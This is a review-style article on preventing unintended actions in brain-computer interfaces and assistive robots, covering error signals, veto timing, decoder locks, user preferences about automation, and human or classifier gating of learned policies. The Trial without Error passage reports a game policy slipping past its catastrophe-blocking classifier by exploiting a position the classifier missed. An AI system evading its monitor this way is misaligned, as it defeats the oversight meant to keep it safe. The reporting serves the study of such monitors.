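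Mistakes in Baxter's task were also unusually easy to correct. With only two objects, the robot could infer the right one from a signal that its choice was wrong. On a table with ten objects, the same signal would leave nine possibilities. The signal also may not reveal what kind of error occurred. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes an experiment with a joystick and two kinds of feedback, one normal and one jittery. A computer could distinguish errors from normal operation under both, but it couldn't distinguish the two kinds of error from each other.

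The detector also usually needs a cue for when to check for an error signal. The switch under Baxter's arm provided one, but nothing marks the moment of a mistake in everyday life. Lopes-Dias and colleagues therefore searched the EEG continuously while 15 people steered a robotic arm with their right hand. In 30% of trials the arm suddenly froze, and the participant regained control once the computer detected an error signal. An arm that drifts slowly toward the wrong cup wouldn't surprise the user at a single moment, as a sudden freeze does, so the error signal would probably be weaker and harder to find.

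The people who need such a device may produce a weaker signal. *Feel Your Reach* describes a similar experiment on eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight without. The injured group's signals had lower peaks on average and varied more in shape. Detection still worked better than chance for participants in either group who had a clear signal, and it required no calibration session beforehand.

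Salazar-Gomez and colleagues also found that when Baxter misread a correction, participants reacted again, producing a second signal about twice as large as the first. In recordings, the computer classified this second signal correctly 74% of the time overall and 87% of the time when Baxter had first been right and then switched to the wrong choice. A second check could therefore undo many false vetoes. The team had not yet tried this live, and each extra check would require roughly another 0.8 seconds of EEG.

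*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which uses implant signals that precede an error in cursor control to damp the error as it develops. The user does not have to judge what has gone wrong, so this is closer to automatic stabilization than to a veto.

### How late a person can change their mind

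*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a 2016 experiment in which Schultze-Kraft and colleagues measured how late people can still veto an ordinary movement. After a green light came on, participants waited about two seconds and then pressed a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed before the light turned red.

At first the red light came on at random. The team then used the EEG from those rounds to train a computer to detect the readiness potential, a gradual change in brain activity before a voluntary movement. In the next phase, the computer turned the light red when it detected that change, so participants were trying to cancel a movement their brains had already begun to prepare.

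Participants could cancel the movement if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the foot would have moved. After that "point of no return", they couldn't avoid starting. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of 130 milliseconds by Matsuhashi and Hallett, who used a different method. The figure probably varies from one movement to the next. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by members of the team, adds that it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether the point has passed.

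People can sometimes stop a movement after they have started it. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, people sometimes reduced the force on a sensor slightly, then held back when they saw a stop signal. Other studies have recorded muscle activity in movements that people canceled before they visibly moved. The body appears to have a series of thresholds, with some chance to cancel the movement between them.

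Devices could use the readiness potential as a trigger. This would let an exoskeleton start sooner, perhaps before the user would have moved a healthy hand. The Berlin review warns against triggering critical actions this way, because it leaves the user less time to reconsider. Acting early on an intention to brake might benefit a driver-assistance system, since an unnecessary stop is usually the lesser danger, but acting early wouldn't benefit an arm that pours boiling water.

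Designers of a prosthesis can also choose where the point of no return lies, which the body cannot do. For the foot, that point came 200 milliseconds before it moved. For the slow exoskeleton, by Witkowski and colleagues' standard, it came more than a second after the hand began to close. It comes much earlier when the hand is releasing a full cup, because it is too late to cancel once the fingers open.

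Error signals offer little speed advantage over eye movements. The Baxter system needed 800 milliseconds of EEG before it could decide, about as long as people took to stop a hand with their eyes. Crea and colleagues point out that the brain's usual response to an error does not peak until about 300 milliseconds after the person detects it, which is too late for the last-moment changes people can make to their own movements. They think a brain-based veto might become feasible if researchers find the brain activity that accompanies the decision to cancel. For now, eye movements are about as fast and much more reliable for people who can make them.

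### Unlocking a speech decoder

A veto relies on the user noticing a problem, while a lock keeps the device off until the user asks for it. Kunz and colleagues needed a lock because speaking and thinking overlapped unexpectedly.

Most speech BCIs decode attempted speech, where users try to talk as well as they can. This is tiring, so some would rather use inner speech and only imagine the words. Recordings from implants in the motor cortex of four people with severe speech problems showed that inner speech produces a similar but weaker pattern of activity to attempted speech. In all three people tested with whole sentences, a decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance.

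It could even pick up unprompted words. When two participants silently counted shapes on a screen, a decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. The same two people were later asked to do things like think of a favorite film quote or clear their minds. When they tried to clear their minds, a full-vocabulary decoder still produced an average of about six words for one and five for the other. Most of its output in this test was gibberish, so it was hardly reading thoughts. But a speech device that outputs gibberish when its user is trying to think of nothing is still acting without the user's intent, like a hand that closes at rest.

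To fix this in decoders of attempted speech, the team included inner speech in the training data and labeled it as silence. This works because trying to speak also shifts the overall level of brain activity, a shift the team found even in a man who could move only his eyes. The retrained decoder mostly produced no output during inner speech and was about as accurate on attempted speech as before. The team has so far tested this only on recordings.

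That remedy does not help people who want to communicate by inner speech, so for them the team added the keyword that unlocks the decoder. It chose "chittychittybangbang", which is long, has a distinctive sequence of sounds and rarely comes up by accident. One woman tested the keyword by silently saying 40 sentences twice, once with it and once without.

The 98.75% accuracy means that the system was correct in 79 of 80 trials, which included trials without the keyword. A summary by NINDS, the US research institute for neurological disorders, misinterprets the figure, stating that the system recognized the keyword more than 98% of the time. Kunz and colleagues don't say whether the one error was a missed keyword or a false detection.

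The false unlock rate was therefore either 0 in 40 or 1 in 40. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 7% in the first case and 11% in the second. If the true rate is 1 in 40, and a user silently forms 1,000 sentences a day but wants to share only 50, about 24 private sentences would get through each day.

The team adjusted the language model, which helps choose the most plausible words, so that sentences with and without the keyword were equally probable. This matched the test, but the keyword would be rarer in everyday use. Giving it a lower probability in the model should reduce false unlocks but increase missed ones.

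Once unlocked, the decoder still got 43% of words wrong, with a vocabulary of only 50 words. The error rate for the same woman was 24% in a session about a year earlier that used no keyword, but too much could have changed in a year to attribute the difference to the keyword. The lock controls only whether the system produces output, so the words can be wrong even when the lock works.

### Waking a device with a finger snap

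People who can still control some muscles have simpler options. *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (Eddy, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) tested an armband that reads muscle signals but ignores them until the wearer snaps their fingers. Another snap puts it back to sleep. Twenty people aged 20 to 31 wore it while they walked, wrote, typed, used a phone and drove in a simulator. Every 30 seconds, they got a prompt to wake the armband and either steer a small rolling robot around a course or dismiss an alarm.

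The test strongly supports having some kind of lock. The team ran an ordinary gesture decoder on the recordings to see what would have happened without one. The decoder made ten decisions a second and, on average, detected a command in more than half of them, so the robot would have received several unwanted commands every second. Ignoring low-confidence decisions barely helped, since the decoder was often confident about movements that had nothing to do with the robot. Walking was the exception, because it hardly involves the hands.

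The snap detector compares the last second of muscle activity with 20 snaps that the wearer recorded earlier, allowing for differences in speed. It then takes a majority vote over five successive comparisons, which is a form of dwell. The team set the threshold by asking each person to move around for a minute, wave and tap their fingers, and then choosing a level at which none of these movements activated the armband.

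Eddy and colleagues report that the detector ignored more than 99.9% of unrelated activity. The raw counts are more informative, because at 20 comparisons a second, a 99.9% rate could still mean 72 false activations an hour. Eighteen of the 20 people had no false activations in about 20 minutes of everyday activity each. One had seven, probably because of a badly set threshold, and the team excluded that person from the main results as an outlier. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the method, but some users of a real product would also get a bad threshold.

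The trade-off was that the detector missed 19% of snaps in the robot task and 25% in the alarm task, where people often snapped while doing something else. Those figures exclude another outlier, who had tired muscles and 141 missed snaps. Participants generally preferred misses to false activations, and one compared the lock to the "casing on the big red button", but having to repeat the snap several times in a row annoyed them.

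However, a missed snap can be unsafe. If the armband misses the snap that should wake it, nothing happens, but if it misses the snap that should put it to sleep, it stays live while the wearer goes back to typing. Each use needs both snaps, so at a miss rate of 25% only about 56% of uses would go through without a repeat. The armband plays a sound when it switches, so the wearer may notice when it hasn't. Eddy and colleagues also suggest switching it off after a period of inactivity, but typing looks so much like a stream of commands that the armband might never time out. A limit on total time awake would avoid that, though it could cut off a long task.

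The team thinks a similar lock could help people with prosthetic hands, for example by keeping the grip closed around a hot cup of coffee so that a stray muscle signal can't open it. They haven't tested this, and a person without working fingers couldn't use a finger snap as the command. Seven other gestures, including a flick of the wrist, also stood out well from everyday activity in recordings. These gestures all involve a distinctive movement over time. Holding the wrist bent, which is how many prosthesis users give commands, was too similar to everyday hand activity.

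## What users say and what use at home shows

People may not want automated help even when it raises their success rates. In the trial by Javdani and colleagues, people worked faster with hindsight optimization but tended to prefer the slower method, which left them feeling more in control. Other researchers have asked people with paralysis about such help, and their answers are more mixed than some later papers suggest.

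### Manual control or a robot that fetches

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Kim, Knudsen and colleagues had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a robotic arm for one or two hours a week over three weeks. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same trial in more detail. The team randomly assigned each person to one of two modes. In manual mode, people moved and turned the gripper with separate commands. In autonomous mode, they clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm moved to it and grasped it. Both groups had to fetch six objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor.

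Autonomous mode took much less effort and was faster overall, although the manual users improved with practice until the times were similar by the end. But the manual users were slightly more satisfied. They averaged 2.19, compared with 2.00 for the autonomous users, on a questionnaire scored from −3 to +3 about how the arm affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem.

Each person in this trial used only one mode, so none of them could compare the two, but *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) cites it as one in which people did so and were happier with manual control. The gap in satisfaction was also tiny. If each group had five people, chance alone would produce one that large more than half the time. People who used the autonomous mode scored higher on the self-esteem questions. The trial does show that saving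 people a lot of effort didn't make them noticeably more satisfied. In interviews afterwards, participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy and also that they liked being in charge.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that people forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. Among people using the autonomous mode, those who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while the link was weak among those using the manual mode (−0.30). The conclusion is plausible and matches the loss of trust that Dragan and Srinivasa saw after their aggressive mode failed. But with about five people per group, even a gap this large between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

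### Letting users set the amount of help

Researchers can let people adjust the help and record the settings they choose, rather than asking which mode they like. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, did this with 13 uninjured people and four with spinal cord injuries. The participants steered a robotic arm toward one of two objects with a joystick, and the software blended in its own commands as its confidence about the target rose. Three settings controlled the blending: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it reached its maximum, and the maximum itself.

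Participants first tried the arm with no help and with three preset levels of help. Then they asked for "more", "less" or "a little more", and an operator changed the settings, usually by 0.1 at a time. If someone asked for more and then immediately for less, the next change was half as big. People took about ten minutes to settle on a level they liked, and then did the same for a second task.

In seven of the 34 rounds of tuning, people ended up clearly slower than they had been with maximum help. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that some users will give up speed to keep control. The count is weak evidence for this because their threshold for "clearly slower" was a difference of one standard error. Chance could produce about seven such rounds even if people were equally fast at both levels of help.

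The change between the two tasks is better evidence. The uninjured participants reduced the help and got slower, while the four with injuries increased it and got faster. Both changes were statistically significant. So some people did trade performance for control, but they were the ones who found the joystick easiest to use.

Gopinath and colleagues also report that with customized help, the injured participants performed as well as the uninjured ones. However, their test shows only that the remaining difference in speed wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.096), and with four injured participants, it could have missed a sizable difference.

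Collier and colleagues gave 24 people from a general research pool a dial that set the robot's share of control, α, from 0 to 1. Participants could turn it at any time while steering a robot arm to a bottle or to a golf ball on a tee. In 54% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5. This may not reflect a preference for equal control, because the dial started at 0.5 and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't touch it while the arm was moving. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial took too much attention.

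The trials at the extremes are more informative, since people had to choose those settings. About 20% of trials used nearly full robot control, and about 5% used no help. So when these participants made a clear choice, they usually chose more help, even though the team had told them that speed didn't matter.

### Help and the sense of agency

The same 24 people also did trials in which the team set α without telling them its value. After each trial, they rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." As the robot's share of control rose, their ratings fell and the hand took a shorter path, so people tended to feel least in control in the trials with the shortest paths (a correlation of 0.52).

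Some of this trade-off comes from the design of the experiment. There was only one object, the robot had its location, and the robot's commands always pointed straight at the object, so giving the robot more control was bound to straighten the path. Even at full robot control, the arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick, and at a speed the user set, so participants could stop it at any moment by letting go. They kept this important part of their authority but still felt less like the cause of the arm's movement.

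Collier and colleagues suggest that a device could estimate this feeling as it runs, from the angle between the user's command and the movement that results:

$$\theta = \operatorname{arctan2}\left(\lVert a \times u \rVert,\; a \cdot u\right)$$

Suppose the user pushes left while the robot tries to move forward at the same speed, and the arm follows a weighted average of the two commands, where α is the robot's share. The angle between the user's command and the arm's movement is 18° when α is 0.25, 45° when it is 0.5, and 72° when it is 0.75. A device could reduce its help whenever this angle stayed large.

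With a brain decoder, this could backfire. If the user wants to go left but the decoder reads "forward", and the software corrects the arm to the left, the angle is 90° even though the arm is doing what the user wants. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that people generally felt less agency when what they saw differed from their decoded brain signal, but that their sense of agency could stay high when the difference corrected a poorly controlled action.

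Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, had volunteers use EEG to make a robotic hand press a key, and found that those with poorer control over the hand felt less agency. Help that makes the hand do what the user intends more often might therefore increase the sense of agency for someone with a noisy decoder, though the same help would reduce it for someone with a good joystick.

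Researchers can also measure agency without asking for ratings. People tend to judge the delay between their own voluntary action and its result to be shorter than it really is, and this illusion weakens when they feel less responsible for the action. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people aim a mouse. The illusion persisted with mild help, although people knew they were getting it, and largely disappeared with medium or strong help. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, the illusion weakened gradually as automation increased. Both results suggest that a small amount of help does little to reduce people's sense of agency.

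People can have a strong sense of agency without having control. *Mine Works Better* describes an experiment in which people moved a robot with a BCI that worked 80% of the time. When the experimenters added fake successes to bring the rate to 90%, the average agency rating rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. A designer who looked only at these ratings could improve them by hiding missed activations. Agency ratings can show whether help bothers people, but not whether a device is following its user.

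### Eating with a robot

Being fed is a good test of what people want from automation, because the task is tiring, personal and close to the face. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had a robotic arm feed fruit to ten people with limited movement, and eight others judged it from videos. In the mode with the least autonomy, the user decided how the fork should pierce the food, how it should approach the mouth, and when. In three other modes, the robot made one of these decisions itself. The team staged a mistake in each of these three modes, which the robot fixed after one try.

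Participants' ratings of the different modes didn't differ significantly, although the title's question suggests that people turned automation down, and Collier and colleagues summarize the study that way. All the modes were also quite automated, since the robot always planned and carried out the movements. One participant who owned a robotic arm without such software estimated that he needed about 45 minutes to get a single piece of fruit to his mouth. A trial with the team's robot took a minute and a half. The study compared ways of giving orders to a capable robot, so it provides little evidence about whether people would rather steer the arm themselves.

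Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the six people with the most severe impairments gave higher scores on the questions about autonomy. The effect of impairment didn't differ significantly between the robot's modes, so these people seem to have liked the robot more in general, including in its least autonomous mode. The scores therefore don't show that people want more autonomy the less they can move.

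Some participants clearly wanted the robot to have more autonomy. A man paralyzed from the neck down disliked going step by step and wanted to give one command and have the robot "decide everything else", except its speed, which he wanted to set himself. Another participant liked autonomy until something went wrong, and then wanted the robot to ask him what to do. These comments can't show how common such wishes are, but they show that people may want to control one part of a task but not another, which a single dial from manual to autonomous doesn't allow.

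### Effort, mistakes and visibility

Effort explains much of the disagreement. People have little reason to accept help with something they can do easily. This may be why uninjured participants lowered the level of help while injured ones raised it, and why users of the manual arm were satisfied once practice had made them fast. The feeding modes may have earned similar ratings because automating one decision out of three saved no noticeable effort. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) found that people with and without spinal cord injuries differ in how they use a robotic arm and how hard they find it, so results from students are a poor guide to what disabled users will choose. Collier and colleagues give the same warning about their own results.

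The consequences of mistakes also matter, but there is less evidence about them. Participants in the feeding study said they would accept failures to pick up food about 30% of the time and failures to deliver it to the mouth about 25% of the time. These rates are surprisingly high, and the difference between them is small given that delivery failures involve a fork near the face. But participants were guessing about a robot that recovered at once, in a laboratory where an operator was ready to stop it. The deliberate mistakes lowered ratings only slightly, and not significantly.

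Help may also bother people less when they don't notice it. In the study by Collier and colleagues, most people could tell two levels of help apart when α differed by 0.2, but not when it differed by 0.1. Nobody in the feeding study noticed when the robot waited an extra five seconds before approaching. In *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025), people did notice the help. Wheelchair users did well at moving objects and handling laundry with an assistive robot, but they spoke of the robot as having a will of its own, and one said "it did what it wanted".

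None of these studies varied how visible the help was while keeping its strength the same, so this explanation is largely untested. Hiding the help would also make users slow to stop the robot, because they couldn't tell what it was about to do.

### Ten meals at home

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a later feeding robot, designed on the assumption that things will go wrong and users should be able to deal with them. People control it through a web page on their own phone or tablet, with whatever input method they already use, such as a stylus, voice commands or a joystick moved with the mouth. They pick a piece of food in the camera image, and the robot spears it and brings it to them. By default, the robot waits for a command before each stage, but users can let it continue by itself once it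 detects food on the fork or a face. They can pause it during any movement, send it back or steer it themselves.

The robot has several ways to stop that don't depend on the web page. A large button within the user's reach stops the arm. The arm also stops if it meets a force near the face greater than about the weight of a 100-gram object. A separate program checks the sensors and the button 60 times a second, and the arm stops if it receives no "all clear" for half a second. This means a crashed program or a loose connection also stops the arm.

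The button matters because people who used voice commands or a mouth joystick couldn't give commands while they were chewing or talking. They were therefore without their usual way to control the robot for much of the meal.

Six people with impaired movement, one of whom had helped design the system, first used it to eat a meal on a university campus. Users solved 47 problems themselves, and researchers stepped in 24 times. Of the 47 problems, 22 came in one meal where pop-ups kept covering the web page. Users rated the robot's ease of use from F to A+. The F came from a man who could sometimes feed himself another way, which again suggests that the value of help depends on what people can do without it.

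The co-designer, a 43-year-old man with a high spinal cord injury, then used it at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in only five of those meals. In some lighting, it mistook reflections on his forehead for a face, so a caregiver put a cap on him. When such fixes didn't work, he didn't want the robot moving toward his eyes on its own, so he steered it himself and adjusted its resting position so that a single button press would bring the fork to his mouth.

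He called the experience "weirdly empowering", although eating took him much longer. He ate while watching a film and while a caregiver did the laundry, but he couldn't eat while working because he had to watch the robot and couldn't dictate with his mouth full. He expected that if setup took too long, his caregivers would rather feed him themselves, and he thought that would be reasonable.

The study had one unusually committed user, who is also a coauthor of the paper, and researchers set up the robot and monitored its software at every meal. Five days is also too short to tell whether he would have kept using it. But a study like this can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, and Nanavati and colleagues say they hadn't realized how often he would need to adjust the robot or take over.

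### Switching a BCI on and off

Someone who uses a BCI every day has to be able to start and stop it, and with EEG they usually need another person's help. Zulauf-Czaja, Al-Taleb and colleagues (2021), in *On the way home*, taught the caregivers of people with recent spinal cord injuries to set up a system for hand therapy. All the sessions took place in a hospital. When the user tried to move the hand and the EEG stayed below a threshold for one second, electrodes on the forearm made the wrist bend and straighten. Setup took about 40 minutes at first and 27 by the end of training, and it fell to 14 for the three pairs of patient and caregiver who carried on by themselves.

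The user could start the stimulation through the EEG but not stop it that way. Once started, it ran for a fixed time, typically seven or eight seconds. The program had a stop button on the screen, but a person with weak hands might need the caregiver to press it.

Users can't take off an implant, so *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (Sankaran, Moses and colleagues, 2023) proposes a separate, highly reliable signal for switching the decoder on and off. The signal could be an attempted hand movement, which the same implant can distinguish from attempted speech, or a movement the user can still make, such as a glance or foot movement. It could also open a menu, start a correction or approve an important message before it is sent.

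If the hand signal comes from the speech implant, a failure of the implant would disable both the voice and the switch, whereas a foot switch would still work. Sankaran and colleagues also suggest that users might switch off either the decoding or the flow of brain data itself. Stopping the data protects privacy better, but then no brain signal can turn the system back on. A user who can't move at all would need someone else to turn it on, and would have no working voice to ask for help.

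They also recommend a detector that checks whether the user is trying to speak before the main decoder runs. One such detector caught 98% of attempted words. That figure doesn't measure how often it fires when the user isn't trying to speak, which is what matters when the user is listening to a friend. Sankaran and colleagues thought private inner speech was very unlikely to show up in the brain's motor areas. Kunz and colleagues later picked up traces of silent counting there, so a lock such as their keyword now looks more necessary than it did in 2023.

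False activations are particularly awkward in conversation. Users can correct text on a screen before sending it, but if the device speaks aloud with almost no delay, they can correct a wrong word only after others have heard it. The method of control can also disrupt conversation. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, people preferred voice commands when they ate alone but rated the web page higher when they had company.

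In speech devices, a language model makes the decoder's output more accurate by favoring likely sentences, but it can also change an unusual message into a more common one. Sankaran and colleagues recommend letting users decide how much weight the model gets, and putting accuracy ahead of speed when the stakes are high, as in legal testimony. They based this advice on research and on existing communication aids, and knew of no studies in which future users had helped design a speech BCI.

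At night, the balance between the two kinds of error changes again. The woman with the caregiver alarm in the study by Leinders and colleagues chose to reduce false calls rather than missed ones. A user more afraid of being left without help might have chosen the opposite. Her case shows that users can make this choice, but one person's choice is not enough to justify a default setting.

Other people may also need to stop a device. In the feeding studies, an operator or researcher was always present to do so. A stop button that anyone can press seems an obvious precaution for a device that can injure someone, such as a robotic arm. But a caregiver who shuts down a speech BCI also silences the user, perhaps in the middle of an objection, so the user needs a way to turn it back on.

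The US Food and Drug Administration published guidance in 2021 on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation. The guidance makes nonbinding recommendations on laboratory tests, animal tests and clinical study design. It doesn't set a maximum number of false activations per hour, so developers have to make their own case for what is safe. Accuracy during daytime sessions would be weak evidence of safety, since a decoder can work well by day and still misfire often while its user sleeps.

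## Experiments in which a person or a classifier blocks a learned policy

A dwell rule or an eye veto protects against a misread command from a person. When a learned policy chooses the actions, there is no command to decode, but a person or a classifier has to recognize bad actions. Researchers tried this first in video games and then on robots.

### Blocking catastrophes in video games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) addresses how a policy can learn by trial and error without ever making certain errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't prevent those errors, because the policy learns that an action is bad by trying it.

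The team put a person between the policy and three Atari games. At each step, the person saw the screen and the policy's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the policy received a penalty. The team then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold to let fewer catastrophic actions through, even if that meant blocking more safe ones. The person worked for 4.5 hours with the game slowed down, and the Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

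Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment and didn't need to be good at the game. An error that turns out to be fatal only hundreds of frames later would have been much harder to block.

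The policies caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped a policy that the team had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Blocking worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment makes the player repeat the first level, which earns more points than playing the harder second level. An early Blocker mostly prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the policy learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, a position the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The team spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which lowered the rate to 0.0001 deaths per frame, one fiftieth of the 0.005 without oversight. At that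 rate, about 1,600 deaths would still occur in 16 million frames.

Penalties without blocking also failed to eliminate catastrophes, though they made them rare. Even after a policy had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%, apparently because it forgot to avoid such actions once it stopped taking them. Blocking therefore has to continue after the policy seems to have learned.

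Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where *t* is the time a person needs per observation, *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the policy had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a policy that was already that careful would take 110 days of nonstop watching.

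In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and a policy might need 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms. The team estimates that this would take "at least a year" of human time, but at 0.8 seconds per frame it would take two and a half years. People would most like to deploy policies that rarely err, but these policies provide the fewest examples for training a gate.

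### Taking over when the policy errs

In robotics, the person usually does more than block. They take over and steer, and the policy learns from the correction.

When a policy simply copies demonstrations, a small error puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes a larger error, and so on. DAgger addresses this by collecting a person's corrections in the situations that the policy leads to. However, at every step it chooses at random, with weighted odds, whether the person or the policy is in control. To a driver, this feels like a lag in the steering, and the corrections get worse.

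Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave the switch to the person:

$$a = g(x)\,a_{\text{person}} + (1-g(x))\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

Here *g(x)* is 1 when the person judges situation *x* to be unsafe and 0 otherwise. Because the weight is always 0 or 1, the formula can't average two safe paths into a collision, as linear blending can. The policy drives until the person sees trouble coming and takes the wheel. The person then steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the actions from these takeovers go into the training data. The team then retrains the policy and repeats the process.

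Kelly and colleagues tested this on a road where the car had to weave between parked cars. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road, while a policy trained only to copy demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. Each policy drove only about a kilometer, so they treat this result as a reason for further testing.

The team also used the takeovers to estimate when to distrust the policy. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the team called their disagreement "doubt". The software recorded the doubt at each takeover, and the team used the average of the last quarter of these records as a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about once every 130 meters when it started in situations with doubt above the threshold and once every 1.6 kilometers when it started below it. Doubt therefore helped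 predict collisions, at least on a road much like the one used in training. The team used the threshold only to evaluate the policy and left automatic switching for later work.

Kelly and colleagues note that their method is unsuitable when a person can't recognize danger and react quickly enough. It also requires the person to watch constantly.

### Letting the robot ask for help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot call the person instead. It asks for help in situation *s* when

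$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta_h \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s) > \beta_h$$

Novelty is again the disagreement among several networks. Risk is 1 minus an estimate of the chance that the policy will complete the task, with later success counting for less. The risk test is included because a familiar situation, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth, can still be difficult.

The robot takes control back only when its own action nearly matches the person's and the risk is below a second, lower threshold, which is a form of hysteresis. The user sets only a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the software derives the request thresholds from past values. The full 1% applies to each test separately, so in one experiment the robot made requests in about 1.9% of steps.

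Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where *C* is the number of takeovers, *I* is the average number of actions in each, and *L* is the time lost in switching attention. Ten people supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring onto a peg. With the methods in which the robot asks, they also played a memory card game between requests. Two of these methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, ask when they predict that the person would act differently from the policy.

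| Method | Who starts a takeover | Takeovers | Human actions | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

If each switch counts as ten steps, the burden is about 258 steps with ThriftyDAgger and 455 with SafeDAgger. The formula gives 304 for HG-DAgger, but that is too low because it leaves out the monitoring: people using HG-DAgger had to watch all three robots for the full 350 steps.

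When a person supervised one robot, both HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 trials with human help. Without help, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials and the one trained with HG-DAgger in 57, so the robot's requests for help also seem to have produced better training data. During supervision, letting the robot request help seems to be useful mainly because it frees people who are looking after several robots. It didn't free them much, since even with ThriftyDAgger they were steering a robot in about half of all time steps.

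The team also removed the novelty test, so the robot relied only on its estimate of its chance of success. It then succeeded in only 12 of 20 trials, even though help was available, because it didn't ask for it when it misjudged that chance.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) transfers even more of the supervisor's work to software. A second learned program decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with a person as backup.

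### Failure detectors for large robot models

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as the π0.5 model that moved the mug. These large policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they trained on but only 30–60% at new ones. A detector that warned of a coming failure would let the robot stop or call someone.

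*SAFE* trains a small neural network to detect failures from the VLA's internal features, the numbers it computes before choosing an action. The network learns from successful and failed attempts, and outputs a failure score at each moment. In simulation, its AUROC on tasks not used in training was 0.77 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Using the VLA's own confidence in its actions to detect failures gave an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.62.

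Designers often use conformal prediction to turn scores into alarms. In the simplest version, they record the highest score from each of, for example, 99 successful attempts and set the alarm threshold at the 80th smallest of these scores. A new successful attempt then has at most a 20% chance of setting off a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, and it holds only if the new attempt resembles the old ones.

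*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that this holds only approximately on new tasks, but reports that scores looked stable enough for the thresholds to carry over. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well thresholds carried over on 218 simulated tasks, using another detector that reads internal features. They counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure. For the results in the table, the designers set a target of at most 20% false alarms.

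| Way of setting the threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures flagged in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures flagged in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| Joint limits on false alarms and missed failures | 10% | 58% | 16% | 37% |

On new tasks, conformal prediction gave nearly twice as many false alarms as the designers had asked for. The joint method kept false alarms below the limit on average, but only by catching far fewer failures. Conformal prediction with a 10% target did almost the same on new tasks, with 16% false alarms and 35% of failures flagged in time. Unlike conformal prediction, the joint method sets no threshold when the data can't support both limits, as happened in 7 of 14 test runs, so a designer can learn of the problem before switching the robot on.

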